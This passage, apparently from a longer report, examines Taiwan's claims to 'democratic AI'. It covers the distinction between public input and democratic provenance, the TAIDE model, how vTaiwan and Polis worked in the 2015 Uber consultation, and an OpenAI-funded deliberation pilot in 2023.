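# Taiwan as a test of democratic AI: public deliberation, the TAIDE language model and chips

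## The senses of democratic AI and the Taiwanese setting

Companies, governments and researchers use the term "democratic AI" in different senses. Some use it to mean AI whose behaviour or regulation the public helped to decide, and others to mean AI that comes from a democratic country and that no authoritarian government controls. Both meanings matter to Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims as its territory. Its government has held public deliberations on AI since 2023 and funds a family of language models called TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine). Companies on the island make most of the world's advanced chips.

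### Democratic input and democratic provenance

In the sense of *democratic input*, AI is democratic when the public helps decide how it behaves or how the law regulates it. Academic writers tend to use the term "democratic AI" in a similar way. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) counts an AI system as democratic if democratic processes substantively influenced or directly controlled its development and governance. It counts a process as democratic if participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. Elections qualify, and so do citizens' assemblies, in which people drawn by lot hear evidence and then recommend or decide. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, once had a similar idea. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered grants for experiments in which a broadly representative group would deliberate and then settle what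 rules AI should follow.

*Democratic provenance* is the sense in which AI counts as democratic because its makers, training text or hardware come from a democracy. Two years after its call for experiments, OpenAI (2025) announced a programme to build data centres with friendly governments and thereby "spread democratic AI". It defined the phrase without reference to any country, by principles such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, preventing governments from using it to amass control, and a free market. But the company added that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, and its aims in a companion note on security included a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". OpenAI mentioned public input in the announcement only as a subject for future collaboration.

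The push was also commercial, since OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Hendrix's *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (2025) raised a more basic doubt about whether a partnership with Washington advances democracy when, as he sees it, democracy in the United States is itself faltering. The same doubt applies to any model that counts as democratic because of where it was built, since an election or a coup can end that standing without any change to the model.

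The provenance sense is also fairly new, at least among AI companies. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how the companies used the word and found four meanings: wider use of AI, a wider circle of developers, a wider share in the profits, and a public say in governance, which is democratic input. Provenance is not among the four. The closest thing to it in the paper is a remark by Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so they should be able to build the technology for themselves.

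Provenance itself has three parts, and a model may come from a democracy in one of them and not in another:

- *The maker.* This is the company or agency that trains the model and decides what it will refuse to do. Several makers may share one model, because developers often build on each other's work.
- *The text.* A model picks up vocabulary, facts and slant from what it reads. This matters more to Taiwan than to most democracies, because Taiwan shares a language with a state that censors its press. Taiwan writes it in Traditional characters and mainland China in Simplified ones.
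- *The hardware.* Someone designs and manufactures the chips, and someone owns the data centre in which the model runs and can switch it off.

Officials do not give these parts equal weight. Hou Yi-hsiu, Taiwan's deputy digital minister, said in September 2026 that sovereign AI (AI that a state can build, run or control without depending on others) was about more than computing power. According to UDN's *AI Agent 掀工作流程革命 數發部：打造可信任 AI 治理生態* (2026), she said the model should be replaceable and the data controllable. On that view, who makes the model does not matter much, as long as the country can switch makers and keep its data.

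An invented example shows that a model can have democratic provenance without democratic input, or the reverse. Suppose that a city in a democracy is choosing between two models for a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. A domestic company trained the first, Alder, on domestic newspapers and public records, using domestic chips. Its engineers wrote the rules for its answers, and no resident had a say. A company in an authoritarian state trained the second, Birch, on censored text, using that state's own chips, and then let anyone download and modify it. Before using Birch, the city draws 80 residents by lot. They spend three weekends deciding how the chatbot should treat, for instance, a claimant who admits an old mistake on a form, and the city council commits in advance to training Birch on their rules. Alder therefore has democratic provenance but no democratic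 input, while Birch has the reverse. It is not obvious which is more democratic, because the residents' rules don't address the politics that Birch absorbed from censored text, and Alder's domestic origin doesn't help a claimant whom it treats unfairly.

### Martial law, Beijing and the Sunflower movement

Taiwan's democracy is young. The Kuomintang (KMT), the Nationalist party that was then losing a civil war to the Chinese Communist Party, moved its government to the island in 1949 and kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Taiwan's Presidential Office's *Taiwan's Vibrant Democracy, Moving Forward with the World* credits the change to the civic movements of the 1980s, which campaigned on issues from press freedom to farming. Voters first elected their president directly in 1996. Boston Global Forum's *Minister Lin Chia-lung touts "tech governance" at AI x Democracy Forum* (2026) summarises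 a speech in which Lin, the foreign minister, noted that martial law ended in the same year that Morris Chang founded the chipmaker TSMC.

The People's Republic of China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Around the 1996 election it tested missiles and held military exercises near the island, actions that Infoplease's *Taiwan* describes as an effort to inhibit moves towards democracy and independence. The Taiwanese government maintains in *Politics and Diplomacy* that neither side is subordinate to the other and that the island's future depends on the will of its people. Its timeline, *History*, adds that the People's Republic has never exercised sovereignty there. Whatever one thinks of the legal argument, where AI comes from matters in Taipei in a way it might not in Lisbon, because an authoritarian state next door wants the island.

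In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament and stopped a trade agreement with China, in what became known as the Sunflower movement. Many of them objected as much to how the KMT had hurried the agreement through committee as to closer dependence on China, so the protest was about both the public's say in decisions and foreign control. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers that had been making more usable versions of government websites since 2012, helped to broadcast the occupation. They spoke of "forking the government", after the programmers' term for copying code and developing it separately. Later in 2014 people from the same circle began vTaiwan, a volunteer-run process that brings citizens, stakeholders and officials together on digital policy, often using the opinion-mapping software Polis.

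Audrey Tang, a programmer from g0v, joined the cabinet in October 2016 as a minister without portfolio for digital affairs, as OCAC News recounts, and became the first head of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs on 27 August 2022. In *Speech at LSE IDEAS*, given in London in 2023, Tang hoped that activists who copied government code would "merge back" their improvements, so that the state and its volunteers would maintain one shared system.

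### Who makes AI policy

Voters elect the president, who appoints the premier to lead the cabinet, or Executive Yuan. The parliament, or Legislative Yuan, does not vote on the appointment of the premier or the ministers, according to the government's *Political System*. It passes the laws, and the president's party lacks a majority there. In the January 2024 election the KMT won 52 of the 113 seats, the president's Democratic Progressive Party 51, the Taiwan People's Party eight and independents two. The cabinet can ask the parliament to reconsider a bill, but a simple majority can refuse. Legislators refused in June 2024, voting 62 to 51 to keep amendments that extended their own powers (Taipei Times, 2024). A minister who accepts a recommendation from the public can therefore change the ministry's own guidelines at once, but needs votes from other parties to change a statute.

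The digital ministry and the National Science and Technology Council, or science council, both under the cabinet, handle most of the work on AI. The science council funds TAIDE. The digital ministry is small, with a legal cap of 598 staff, and Tang told the London audience that it was unusual in combining public participation, the promotion of digital industry and cybersecurity. In May 2023 it joined the alignment assemblies, a series of public deliberations on AI that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organisation, had just begun with its partners. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* states that the target is for "everyone to determine the development direction of AI".

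The division has held under the AI Basic Act, which the parliament passed in December 2025. The science council drafts the national guidelines and the digital ministry classifies risks, while a new committee under the premier oversees both, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). The ministry consults the public about AI, but TAIDE is funded by the council, which was not set up to consult. A proposal from an assembly therefore has to pass from the ministry to the council before it can affect TAIDE.

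### How developers make a language model

How much such a proposal can change a model depends on the stage of training at which it is introduced. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out more or less random. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers run huge amounts of raw text through the model in small pieces called tokens. At every point the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −log *p*. If the model gives "Taipei" a probability of 0.1 in the sentence "The capital of Taiwan is Taipei", the penalty is about 2.3 (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. After training on trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the slant of its sources.

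The product is a *base model*, a general model that a developer can train further. It continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Training a large one can take thousands of specialised chips and months of computing, so few organisations build one from scratch.

A developer who cannot afford that can take a base model whose weights another company has published and continue training it on new raw text, such as Taiwanese newspapers. This is called *continued pretraining*. The method and the penalty are the same, but training starts from the published weights. The model shifts towards the new vocabulary and facts and keeps much of what it learned earlier.

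*Fine-tuning* comes last and teaches the model how to behave. Developers train it on sample questions with good answers, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and train it towards the ones those people prefer. In one variant, *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles and an AI judges the answers against them.

Members of the public could in principle have a say at any stage, for instance over which newspapers to include. In practice, a list of rules fits most naturally into fine-tuning, so the residents' decisions would enter Birch there and leave its pretraining largely unchanged. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has done something similar. As Ovadya and colleagues describe, it had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and evaluate principles for a model. The company removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a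 research model on them. It also used one clause in training a model that it released.

### Four questions for every case

One clause from the public counts for something, but it is much less than the public writing the rules. Descriptions of public input can easily blur such differences, and four questions help to make them clear.

*Who could take part?* An open website attracts people who already care about the subject. Choosing people by lot gives a better cross-section, although those invited can decline. Who attends an invitation-only workshop depends on whoever drew up the list.

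A public deliberation may produce opinions that officials have to interpret, or a text that someone could put straight into a law or a training run.

*Who had to respond?* Here the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose is useful. It runs from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5. Applied to the city and its chatbot, it looks like this:

| Level | What happens to the residents' rules |
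|---|---|
| 0 | The council writes the rules itself |
| 1 | The council reads the residents' report and does as it sees fit |
| 2 | The residents' rules take effect unless the council amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The council has no veto, unless the rules prove infeasible |
| 4 | A binding assembly also meets automatically, for example whenever the city adopts a new model |
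| 5 | Democratic bodies themselves decide when and how such assemblies meet |

The hypothetical council, which bound itself in advance, is at level 3. OpenAI in effect placed its 2023 experiments at level 1, since it did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

A new law or model after an assembly is weak evidence by itself that the assembly had any influence, because officials may have planned it before anyone met. Better evidence would be a draft that changed between its first and last versions in the direction the participants asked for.

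The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that such exercises count as democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he argues that a sample of the public supplies information about what people think but has no authority to act for them. Its members are not elected and do not report back to the public, and whoever convened them can ignore an awkward conclusion. Farrell sees real democracy as a struggle over power and resources that institutions keep within bounds. His argument seems right about a company that consults a sample and answers to no electorate. It is less clear about a government, because ministers and legislators do answer to voters and could give an assembly authority. Whether Taiwan's government did so is discussed under the third and fourth questions.

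### Support and strain between the two senses

Input and provenance support each other when one supplies something the other needs. Control is the clearest example. Residents' rules can enter a model's training only if someone who accepts those rules can train the model, so a government with its own model can act on an assembly's wishes, while a customer of a foreign company might only be able to pass them on. Tang made a claim of this type in London, describing TAIDE as a model that the science council was training with the public's input. But the city could retrain Birch because its foreign maker had published the weights, so the public's influence can be credited to provenance only if an open model from elsewhere would not have worked as well. Input can also support provenance, if an assembly decides what a domestic model is for or which text should go into it, or if public involvement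 gives people a reason to trust it.

Strain arises when pursuing one sense of democratic AI sets back the other. A government might block a foreign service for security reasons without consulting anyone, or after an assembly had asked for open access. Seger and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a government that restricts access to some AI systems because the public wants it to will hinder the wider development that other people call democratic. However, a ban that an elected parliament debated and passed has its own democratic warrant, even without an assembly's support. A less visible form of strain is borrowed credit, where an official cites a consultation to vouch for a product the consultation did not cover, or cites a product's origin when asked what say the public had.

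The two senses may also be unrelated. A country can truthfully claim to have democratic AI in both senses when a ministry holds assemblies and a council trains a model, even if neither activity affects the other.

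## The Uber consultation of 2015: how vTaiwan and Polis work

Taiwan's claim to democratic input is older than its work on AI. It rests mostly on vTaiwan, especially the month in the summer of 2015 when vTaiwan's volunteers asked the public how the law should treat Uber. Moats and Tseng note in *Sorting a Public* that writers on digital democracy often cite this case as vTaiwan's most successful. vTaiwan has since taken the same approach to AI in an OpenAI-funded pilot and a consultation on the AI law.

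### How vTaiwan began

In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio who handled technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. *vTaiwan* (Barry 2016), a sympathetic account by a speaker at a g0v conference, reports that Tsai offered in return to bind the government to the popular will expressed on the platform. Tsai also promised to make sure ministries answered any question within seven days. Volunteers had the site running within weeks.

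vTaiwan began as an ordinary web forum. Three volunteers moderated the posts full time, and a topic typically drew only tens of people. Chia-Liang Kao, one of g0v's founders, had tried Polis on a dispute among the organisers of a programming conference and found that it showed them where they agreed. vTaiwan adopted Polis soon afterwards.

Uber was a harder subject than any the volunteers had handled. Tang explained that the process had been legitimate on earlier topics because every domestic stakeholder turned up and agreed on a working group, so nobody in the press or parliament could deny the consensus. Uber was foreign, and its drivers had no association to represent them. Tang therefore tried to reach all the drivers in Taiwan through their phones, since nearly everyone had one.

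Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, divides vTaiwan's process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. In the Uber case, g0v's facilitators defined the topic and looked for participants. They collected opinions with Polis from mid-July to mid-August 2015, and on 27 August they brought the main parties together in a meeting that anyone could watch online. The transport ministry drafted rules afterwards. Barry writes that in the last stage the government committed to act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet do so.

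### Collecting opinions

UberX let people carry passengers in their own cars. The volunteers asked whether the service, which offered "different choices and experiences", needed to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental companies. The instructions on the poll's page, *UberX 自用車載客*, were to begin each statement with "I feel", put separate feelings in separate statements, and not ask questions or reply to anyone. According to a note, the system was meant to find the different groups of opinion and what they had in common, not to count heads.

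According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the volunteers sent invitations to groups of taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook advertisements to get a better spread of places and a balance of men and women. They stopped recruiting when they thought they had enough people to gauge public feeling. The participants were a broader group than a web forum would attract, but they were still people who had seen a link and chosen to click on it.

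Published accounts give different but broadly consistent figures for the size of that crowd. Moats and Tseng, who worked from the daily voting data, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Small and colleagues, who develop Polis, report close to 2,000 participants and nearly 200 statements, written by only about 100 people. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the developers dropped everyone with fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements to analyse.

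The voting data are the best evidence of how many people's opinions entered the analysis, and they suggest somewhere between 1,200 and 1,700. Some published totals are higher. The magazine Shareable gives 3,000 participants, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung gives more than 4,500, with 145 statements. These participant totals may include visitors who opened the poll and never voted. The 145 could be a count from partway through, since participants and moderators had submitted about 124 statements by 28 July.

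### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in Polis see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that this gives trolls much less reason to troll.

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Most participants never see every statement, so the table has gaps, and it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.

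Polis then turns a table with a hundred or so columns into a picture. Each participant can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Polis uses a standard technique, principal components analysis, to find the line through that space along which participants differ most, and then a second line, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining difference. It plots everyone using those two lines as axes, so people who voted alike end up close together. Because the averages in the gaps pull people who voted rarely towards the middle, the software multiplies their distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves out to twice the distance.

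In the Uber data, the main axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the votes. The other axis, which tracked attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2 per cent. The map therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variation.

Polis then groups the points with an algorithm called *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones. It never tries one, so it will report at least two groups even when people mostly agree.

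The last step is to look for statements that every group supports. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

*P* = (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*)

Here *A* is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement and *N* is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get what Small and colleagues call *group-aware consensus*.

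Suppose that there are two groups, one of 60 people and one of 40, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban Uber until it registers as a taxi company" | 55 agree: 56/62 ≈ 0.90 | 4 agree: 5/42 ≈ 0.12 | 59% | 0.11 |
| "Uber should publish its insurance policy" | 36 agree: 37/62 ≈ 0.60 | 24 agree: 25/42 ≈ 0.60 | 60% | 0.36 |

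An ordinary poll would rate the two statements as almost equally popular. Polis gives the one about insurance more than three times the score of the other because it multiplies the groups' estimates, so a low figure in any group lowers the score. Near-unanimous support in a large group cannot make up for opposition in a small one. To find what sets the groups apart, Polis divides one group's estimate by the estimate for everyone else. For the ban, that ratio is about 7.6.

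The score has weaknesses too. It falls as the number of groups rises, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Four groups that each agree at a rate of 0.6, for example, would give a score of 0.13. The score is also highest for statements that hardly anyone would dispute, whether or not they would help a ministry choose between two rules.

The Uber results show both the value of the method and this last difficulty. Participants split over whether taxi drivers had bad manners but agreed that taxi services could improve. They split over whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated but agreed that fair rules and liability insurance mattered. A pollster with a fixed list of questions might well have asked only the divisive ones. MIT Technology Review counts seven statements with almost universal approval, among them that private passenger vehicles should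 be registered and that drivers should be free to join several fleets. Tang presented six at the August meeting. The counts may differ only because Polis ranks statements by agreement and a person has to decide where to end the list.

### Moderators and the two camps

Small and colleagues present the split between supporters and opponents of Uber as something the data revealed. Moats and Tseng doubt this. To watch the groups form, they obtained daily snapshots of the poll for the month and drew them as networks, with lines from participants to the statements they agreed with.

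Polis divided the participants into four groups on the opening day, 15 July, three by the next day and two by 17 July. Many statements at that point were proposals about insurance or licences that didn't belong to either camp. Plainly partisan statements, about Uber's quality and price compared with taxis, became common only after the software had settled on two groups. Participants could see the groups on screen, and Moats and Tseng suspect that the display hardened them. But they concede that the voting may have been polarising anyway and that nobody can be sure whether the polarisation or the display came first.

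Their evidence about the people running the poll is firmer than their evidence about the algorithm. The organisers' prompt could be answered yes or no, which invites two camps from the outset. A moderator wrote the first ten statements, including "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver". When a participant argued that Uber was an IT company, the moderator added the opposite view, that it belonged to the service industry. Moderators also reworded some statements and deleted others. Four long complaints that the government had failed to enforce its own law against Uber disappeared on the second day. A shorter statement, probably the moderator's, replaced them, saying that officials should suspend Uber and that citizens need not give their opinions. It ended with more disagreement than any other statement in the poll, though we can't know how the originals would have done.

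By Small and colleagues' figures, moderators removed about half of the statements in 2015. This need not imply bad intent. Small and colleagues explain that moderators removed so many because Polis could not yet steer participants towards the most informative statements, though they admit that the method depends on moderators who mean well.

The network drawings are weaker support for the claim that the two camps were artificial. They leave out disagreement, as Moats and Tseng acknowledge, and a division would show most clearly there. The drawings do show that many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and flexible work but objected to its legal position, while many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted it to buy insurance and follow local rules. The groups also changed in size. MIT Technology Review reports that opponents outnumbered supporters about two to one after a few days, but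 Moats and Tseng find that supporters seemed to be ahead by mid-August. Both can be true of an open poll, which is a good reason not to treat its totals as public opinion.

### The meeting of 27 August

About thirty people attended the meeting, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), a website that holds records of Tang's conversations. They included officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, three transport professors, three representatives of Uber, the managers of Taiwan Taxi, a large fleet, and the chairman of the Taipei taxi association. Nearly 200 people were still watching online at the end.

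Tang began with the six points of agreement and noted that some contradicted each other. The transport ministry, Uber and Taiwan Taxi then had about fifteen minutes each to respond, and each found support for what it already believed. The ministry's official argued that Uber was running a taxi business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. He added that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers were among the country's low earners. Uber's managers pointed out that 80 to 90 per cent of participants in both groups wanted new regulations. The taxi company wanted the freedom to charge more for better service, since Uber could raise its fares at busy times and metered taxis could not.

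The most useful exchange was about insurance. Uber had told the audience that it gave passengers NT$20 million of extra cover. A participant asked several times, with growing irritation, which company provided it. Nobody from Uber could say, but its adviser promised to send the policy to Jaclyn Tsai's office. Tsai closed by asking for a clear account of Uber's income in Taiwan so that the tax authorities could check it.

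Nobody asked the participants to agree on a text. Tang called the meeting "stage zero" and promised at least thirty more days of online discussion, followed by working groups. In a later talk, Tang gave a tidier account in which each party answered the public's demands with a concession: Uber would disclose its insurance, the taxi fleet would offer a new class of taxi if the government allowed flexible fares, and the ministry agreed to allow them. The transcript confirms Uber's promise and the fleet's interest in flexible fares. On the new class of taxi, however, the ministry's official said that the government was already working on "high-grade taxis".

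### What became law

In December 2015 the transport ministry sent the cabinet a draft that divided taxis into normal and reserved ones. The normal ones would stay yellow, and operators of reserved taxis could choose their own colour and do without a sign on the roof. The ministry had studied similar laws in Malaysia and Singapore before writing it, the Taipei Times (2016) reported. By the summer of 2016, on Barry's account, the government had pledged to ratify four points from the consultation:

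- Taxis no longer had to be yellow.
- High-end taxis that took bookings by app could operate if they did not undercut metered fares.
- Their apps had to show the car, the driver, an estimated fare and customers' ratings.
- Operators had to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

Much of this matches what participants had asked for. In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang credited the consultation with creating the new category of app-based taxis and letting them charge more when demand rose. But if the ministry was already planning this category, the consultation may have shaped or hastened the reform without causing it. Judging how much influence the participants had would require the ministry's plans from before July 2015.

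The ministry did not change its position on the question in the prompt, whether private drivers could carry passengers under lighter rules than taxis. It had decided in 2014 that Uber was providing a taxi service. In December 2016 it repeated that its existing rules were enough and that Uber should use licensed taxi drivers, according to another report in the Taipei Times (2016). The consensus could not settle the question, because a government can regulate fairly and require insurance whether or not it lets private drivers into the market. The statements that everyone accepted did not cover the point on which the two groups differed, and the ministry decided that point itself.

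Uber did not readily accept that decision. In March 2016, seven months after the meeting, Jaclyn Tsai was still complaining that the company paid no taxes (Liao, 2016, *Executive Yuan urges Uber to pay taxes*). By August the authorities were threatening to order it out of the market. In November Uber appealed to the new president, Tsai Ing-wen, to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, 2016, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*). A month later the parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, which Fortune described as the highest in the world (*Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, 2016). Tang conceded in one talk that UberX had not yet kept its promises on tax, registration and insurance.

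Uber then worked through car-rental companies, under a model that Uber says the ministry agreed to in 2017. In February 2019 the ministry announced an amendment, soon known as the "Uber clause", that required rental companies to charge by the hour or the day and to return each car to its garage after a trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei that April, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019), whose author thought the amendment's real purpose was to protect the established taxi fleets. When the ministry passed the rule in May, Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored more than 7,000 public comments.

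According to Tang, Uber now operates in Taiwan as a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter, and the law that covers it also lets rural co-operatives dispatch cars by app. The provision for co-operatives may owe something to the 2015 meeting, where two speakers suggested starting with remote areas that had few taxis. Tang has also said that Uber became a taxi company because social norms called for it, not because the government forced it, but the fines and the 2019 rule make that hard to accept. The present arrangement resembles the 2015 consensus, but reaching it took four years and a good deal of compulsion.

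### How often the government acted

By August 2018, according to vTaiwan's website, volunteers had used the process in 26 cases, 80 per cent of which had led to "decisive government action". This is the organisers' own figure, and it depends on what counts as action. In the spring of 2016, for example, about 450 people discussed whether shops could sell alcohol online, which merchants and child-protection groups had been deadlocked over for years. They proposed that customers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. Within weeks the government had put this into a draft bill. President Tsai's administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill was never reintroduced. Barry, writing in 2016, had counted the alcohol case among vTaiwan's successes. An act allowing small-scale experiments in financial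 technology, also discussed through vTaiwan, did become law.

Use of vTaiwan slowed after that. When researchers asked about the number of cases in January 2020, Tang said it had "not changed much" (archive.tw, 2020). Participedia lists thirty cases in total.

This was partly because Tang, by then a minister, had rebuilt the method inside the government. A network of participation officers, civil servants whose job is to bring the public into their ministry's work, had handled 60 cases by the same date, about two a month. The Tsai administration also confined vTaiwan to digital matters, reasoning that people who cared about them would be comfortable with the software. Kao thought vTaiwan could have proved its value on pensions or labour law, which mattered to far more people. Karen Yu, a legislator from the president's own party, told MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan was not much of a priority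 for the government and had at times come "close to death". Bertelsmann Stiftung adds that the process had several demanding stages and favoured educated people at ease with technology.

### Whether officials had to respond

Jaclyn Tsai's 2014 offer implied that the government would carry out what the public agreed on, but in practice it was never obliged to. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Kao warned that if ministers kept ignoring results, as they had with alcohol, people would see the process as "openwashing", an empty show of transparency.

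In 2018 Tang hoped that a bill then before the parliament would require the government to support open deliberation on digital issues, though it was unclear what "support" would mean. Four years later Bertelsmann Stiftung still listed the government's freedom to refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan among the process's weaknesses. By contrast, *vTaiwan*, a summary by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes a process that officials must join and a government unit runs. That sounds like the participation officers' network, which other accounts treat as separate from the volunteers' vTaiwan. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues proposed, the 2014 offer would have put vTaiwan at about level 2, but it has operated at level 1, where officials read the results and decide for themselves.

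vTaiwan's defenders answer that the process was meant to help officials and not to overrule them. Its team told PNN, a Taiwanese public-television news site, that civil servants often know how to solve a problem but leave controversial ones alone, because they get no credit for success and the blame for failure. An open record of what the parties can accept makes it safer to act. Beth Noveck, whose laboratory at New York University tracks such projects, told MIT Technology Review that most of them share the fault of binding nobody and that Taiwan's was far more institutionalised than the others.

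This defence has some merit, because it would be hard to justify binding a ministry to the votes of 1,700 people who had clicked on a link, particularly when moderators had removed half of the statements and the organisers said they were not counting heads. But it is a weaker answer to Kao, because a government can keep its discretion and still owe the participants an explanation. Jaclyn Tsai's seven-day rule was an attempt to require one, but it depended on a minister willing to enforce it.

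The government's own platform, Join, comes closer to imposing such a duty. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can post a petition there, and once 5,000 people support it, the relevant agencies must discuss it and reply with reasons. Petitions can cover any subject, from a hospital in the far south to a fishing ban in a marine park. By 2018 nearly five million people had joined, compared with about 200,000 who had ever taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for a proposal to allow wider sales of menstrual cups, which the authorities approved in March 2017.

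Join takes less effort to use than vTaiwan, and its users discuss less. Most only sign a petition, although officials have sometimes added a Polis conversation. In one, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders, and the statements that won agreement across the camps were about preventing the crimes, for instance with alcohol locks in cars. Agencies can reject petitions, and of the 13,853 proposals on Join by June 2022, only 289 had gathered enough supporters to require a response.

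## The OpenAI-funded pilot of 2023 and how laboratories cite Taiwan

In 2023 OpenAI funded a pilot that used vTaiwan's method abroad. About a thousand people, most of them outside Taiwan, discussed how AI should behave and which issues AI governance should address first.

### What Tang and OpenAI wanted from each other

In the spring of 2023 Tang had a video call with Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleague Arka Dhar. The Ministry of Digital Affairs publishes transcripts of such meetings, including *Conversation with OpenAI*. Zaremba said that OpenAI was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy questions. He asked where systems like Polis worked and where they failed. Dhar wanted participants who would represent humanity, not just early adopters or the company's existing users.

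Tang advised OpenAI to choose people by lot for the final stage of a deliberation and to let everyone else help set the agenda online. The online stage should run for about three weeks, because the first statements tend to be angry or very general. OpenAI should also promise in advance to answer the statements with the broadest support, perhaps the top ten or everything above 85 per cent. Tang warned that a host who broke such a promise would seem to be "running a survey for show". An outside body such as Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, could run the process so that rival laboratories could join.

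In return, Tang wanted help with Taiwan's languages. By Tang's count Taiwan has 20 national languages, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could handle only one. Using it to run deliberations would reinforce the dominance of Mandarin and introduce a bias towards Simplified Chinese. Dhar said OpenAI could help.

Tang raised the matter again that autumn with James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI* records Tang's complaint that a user who asked for Taiwanese still got Cantonese. Hairston replied that the company did not yet know the most efficient way to do this work. Tang also asked how OpenAI would ensure that its grant programme was "not just a consultation", and Hairston promised an update. Tang said in passing that the spring conversation had led to OpenAI's post announcing the programme. That post lists Polis and Wikipedia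 among its inspirations, but not vTaiwan.

### A thousand volunteers

OpenAI awarded $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and asked each to involve at least 500 people. One grant went to a partnership between vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based in the United States and Britain. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. The word "recursive" meant that the results of one deliberation should feed into the next, since both the technology and the public's priorities keep changing.

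The team asked an open question about priorities, summarised the answers, and planned to pass contentious topics on to a narrower "deep dive". Participants voted in Polis, but people with different politics often agree about broad priorities, so the map of voters showed few distinct groups. The team therefore added Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that groups ideas instead of people. A language model extracts the arguments from the statements. The software turns each argument into a list of numbers, so that arguments with similar meanings lie close together, and sorts them into clusters. The language model then proposes a label for each cluster. Analysts wrote the final labels, partly because the model had given two clusters nearly the same name.

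The team had no budget for recruitment. It found 528 people for an international group through a website, social media, emails and newsletters, including Effective Altruism London's. Chatham House's youth network supplied another 327 people, and vTaiwan found 212 in Taiwan through its own contacts, social media and direct approaches to stakeholders. The total is 1,067, although Devine and colleagues also say "700+" took part in the online consultations.

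Of the international group, 52 per cent came from Britain, 52 per cent worked in or around AI, and about 65 per cent were men. The group was far from the "broadly representative group" in OpenAI's definition of a democratic process. Devine and colleagues defend its makeup with vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room", which requires the people with a stake in a question to be present but not a cross-section of the public. The principle made more sense for Uber, where the organisers could list the stakeholders, than for AI, which affects nearly everyone.

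### Broad agreement and narrow disagreement

For the deep dive, the team asked what principles should guide AI on subjects such as LGBTQ and women's rights, where human rights may conflict with local laws or customs. It also asked whether an AI's answers should depend on where the user is.

| Group and subject | Statements | 70% or more agreed | 90% or more agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International: priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 | 171 |
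| Taiwan: human rights and local differences | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Youth: human rights and local differences | 51 | 2 | 0 |

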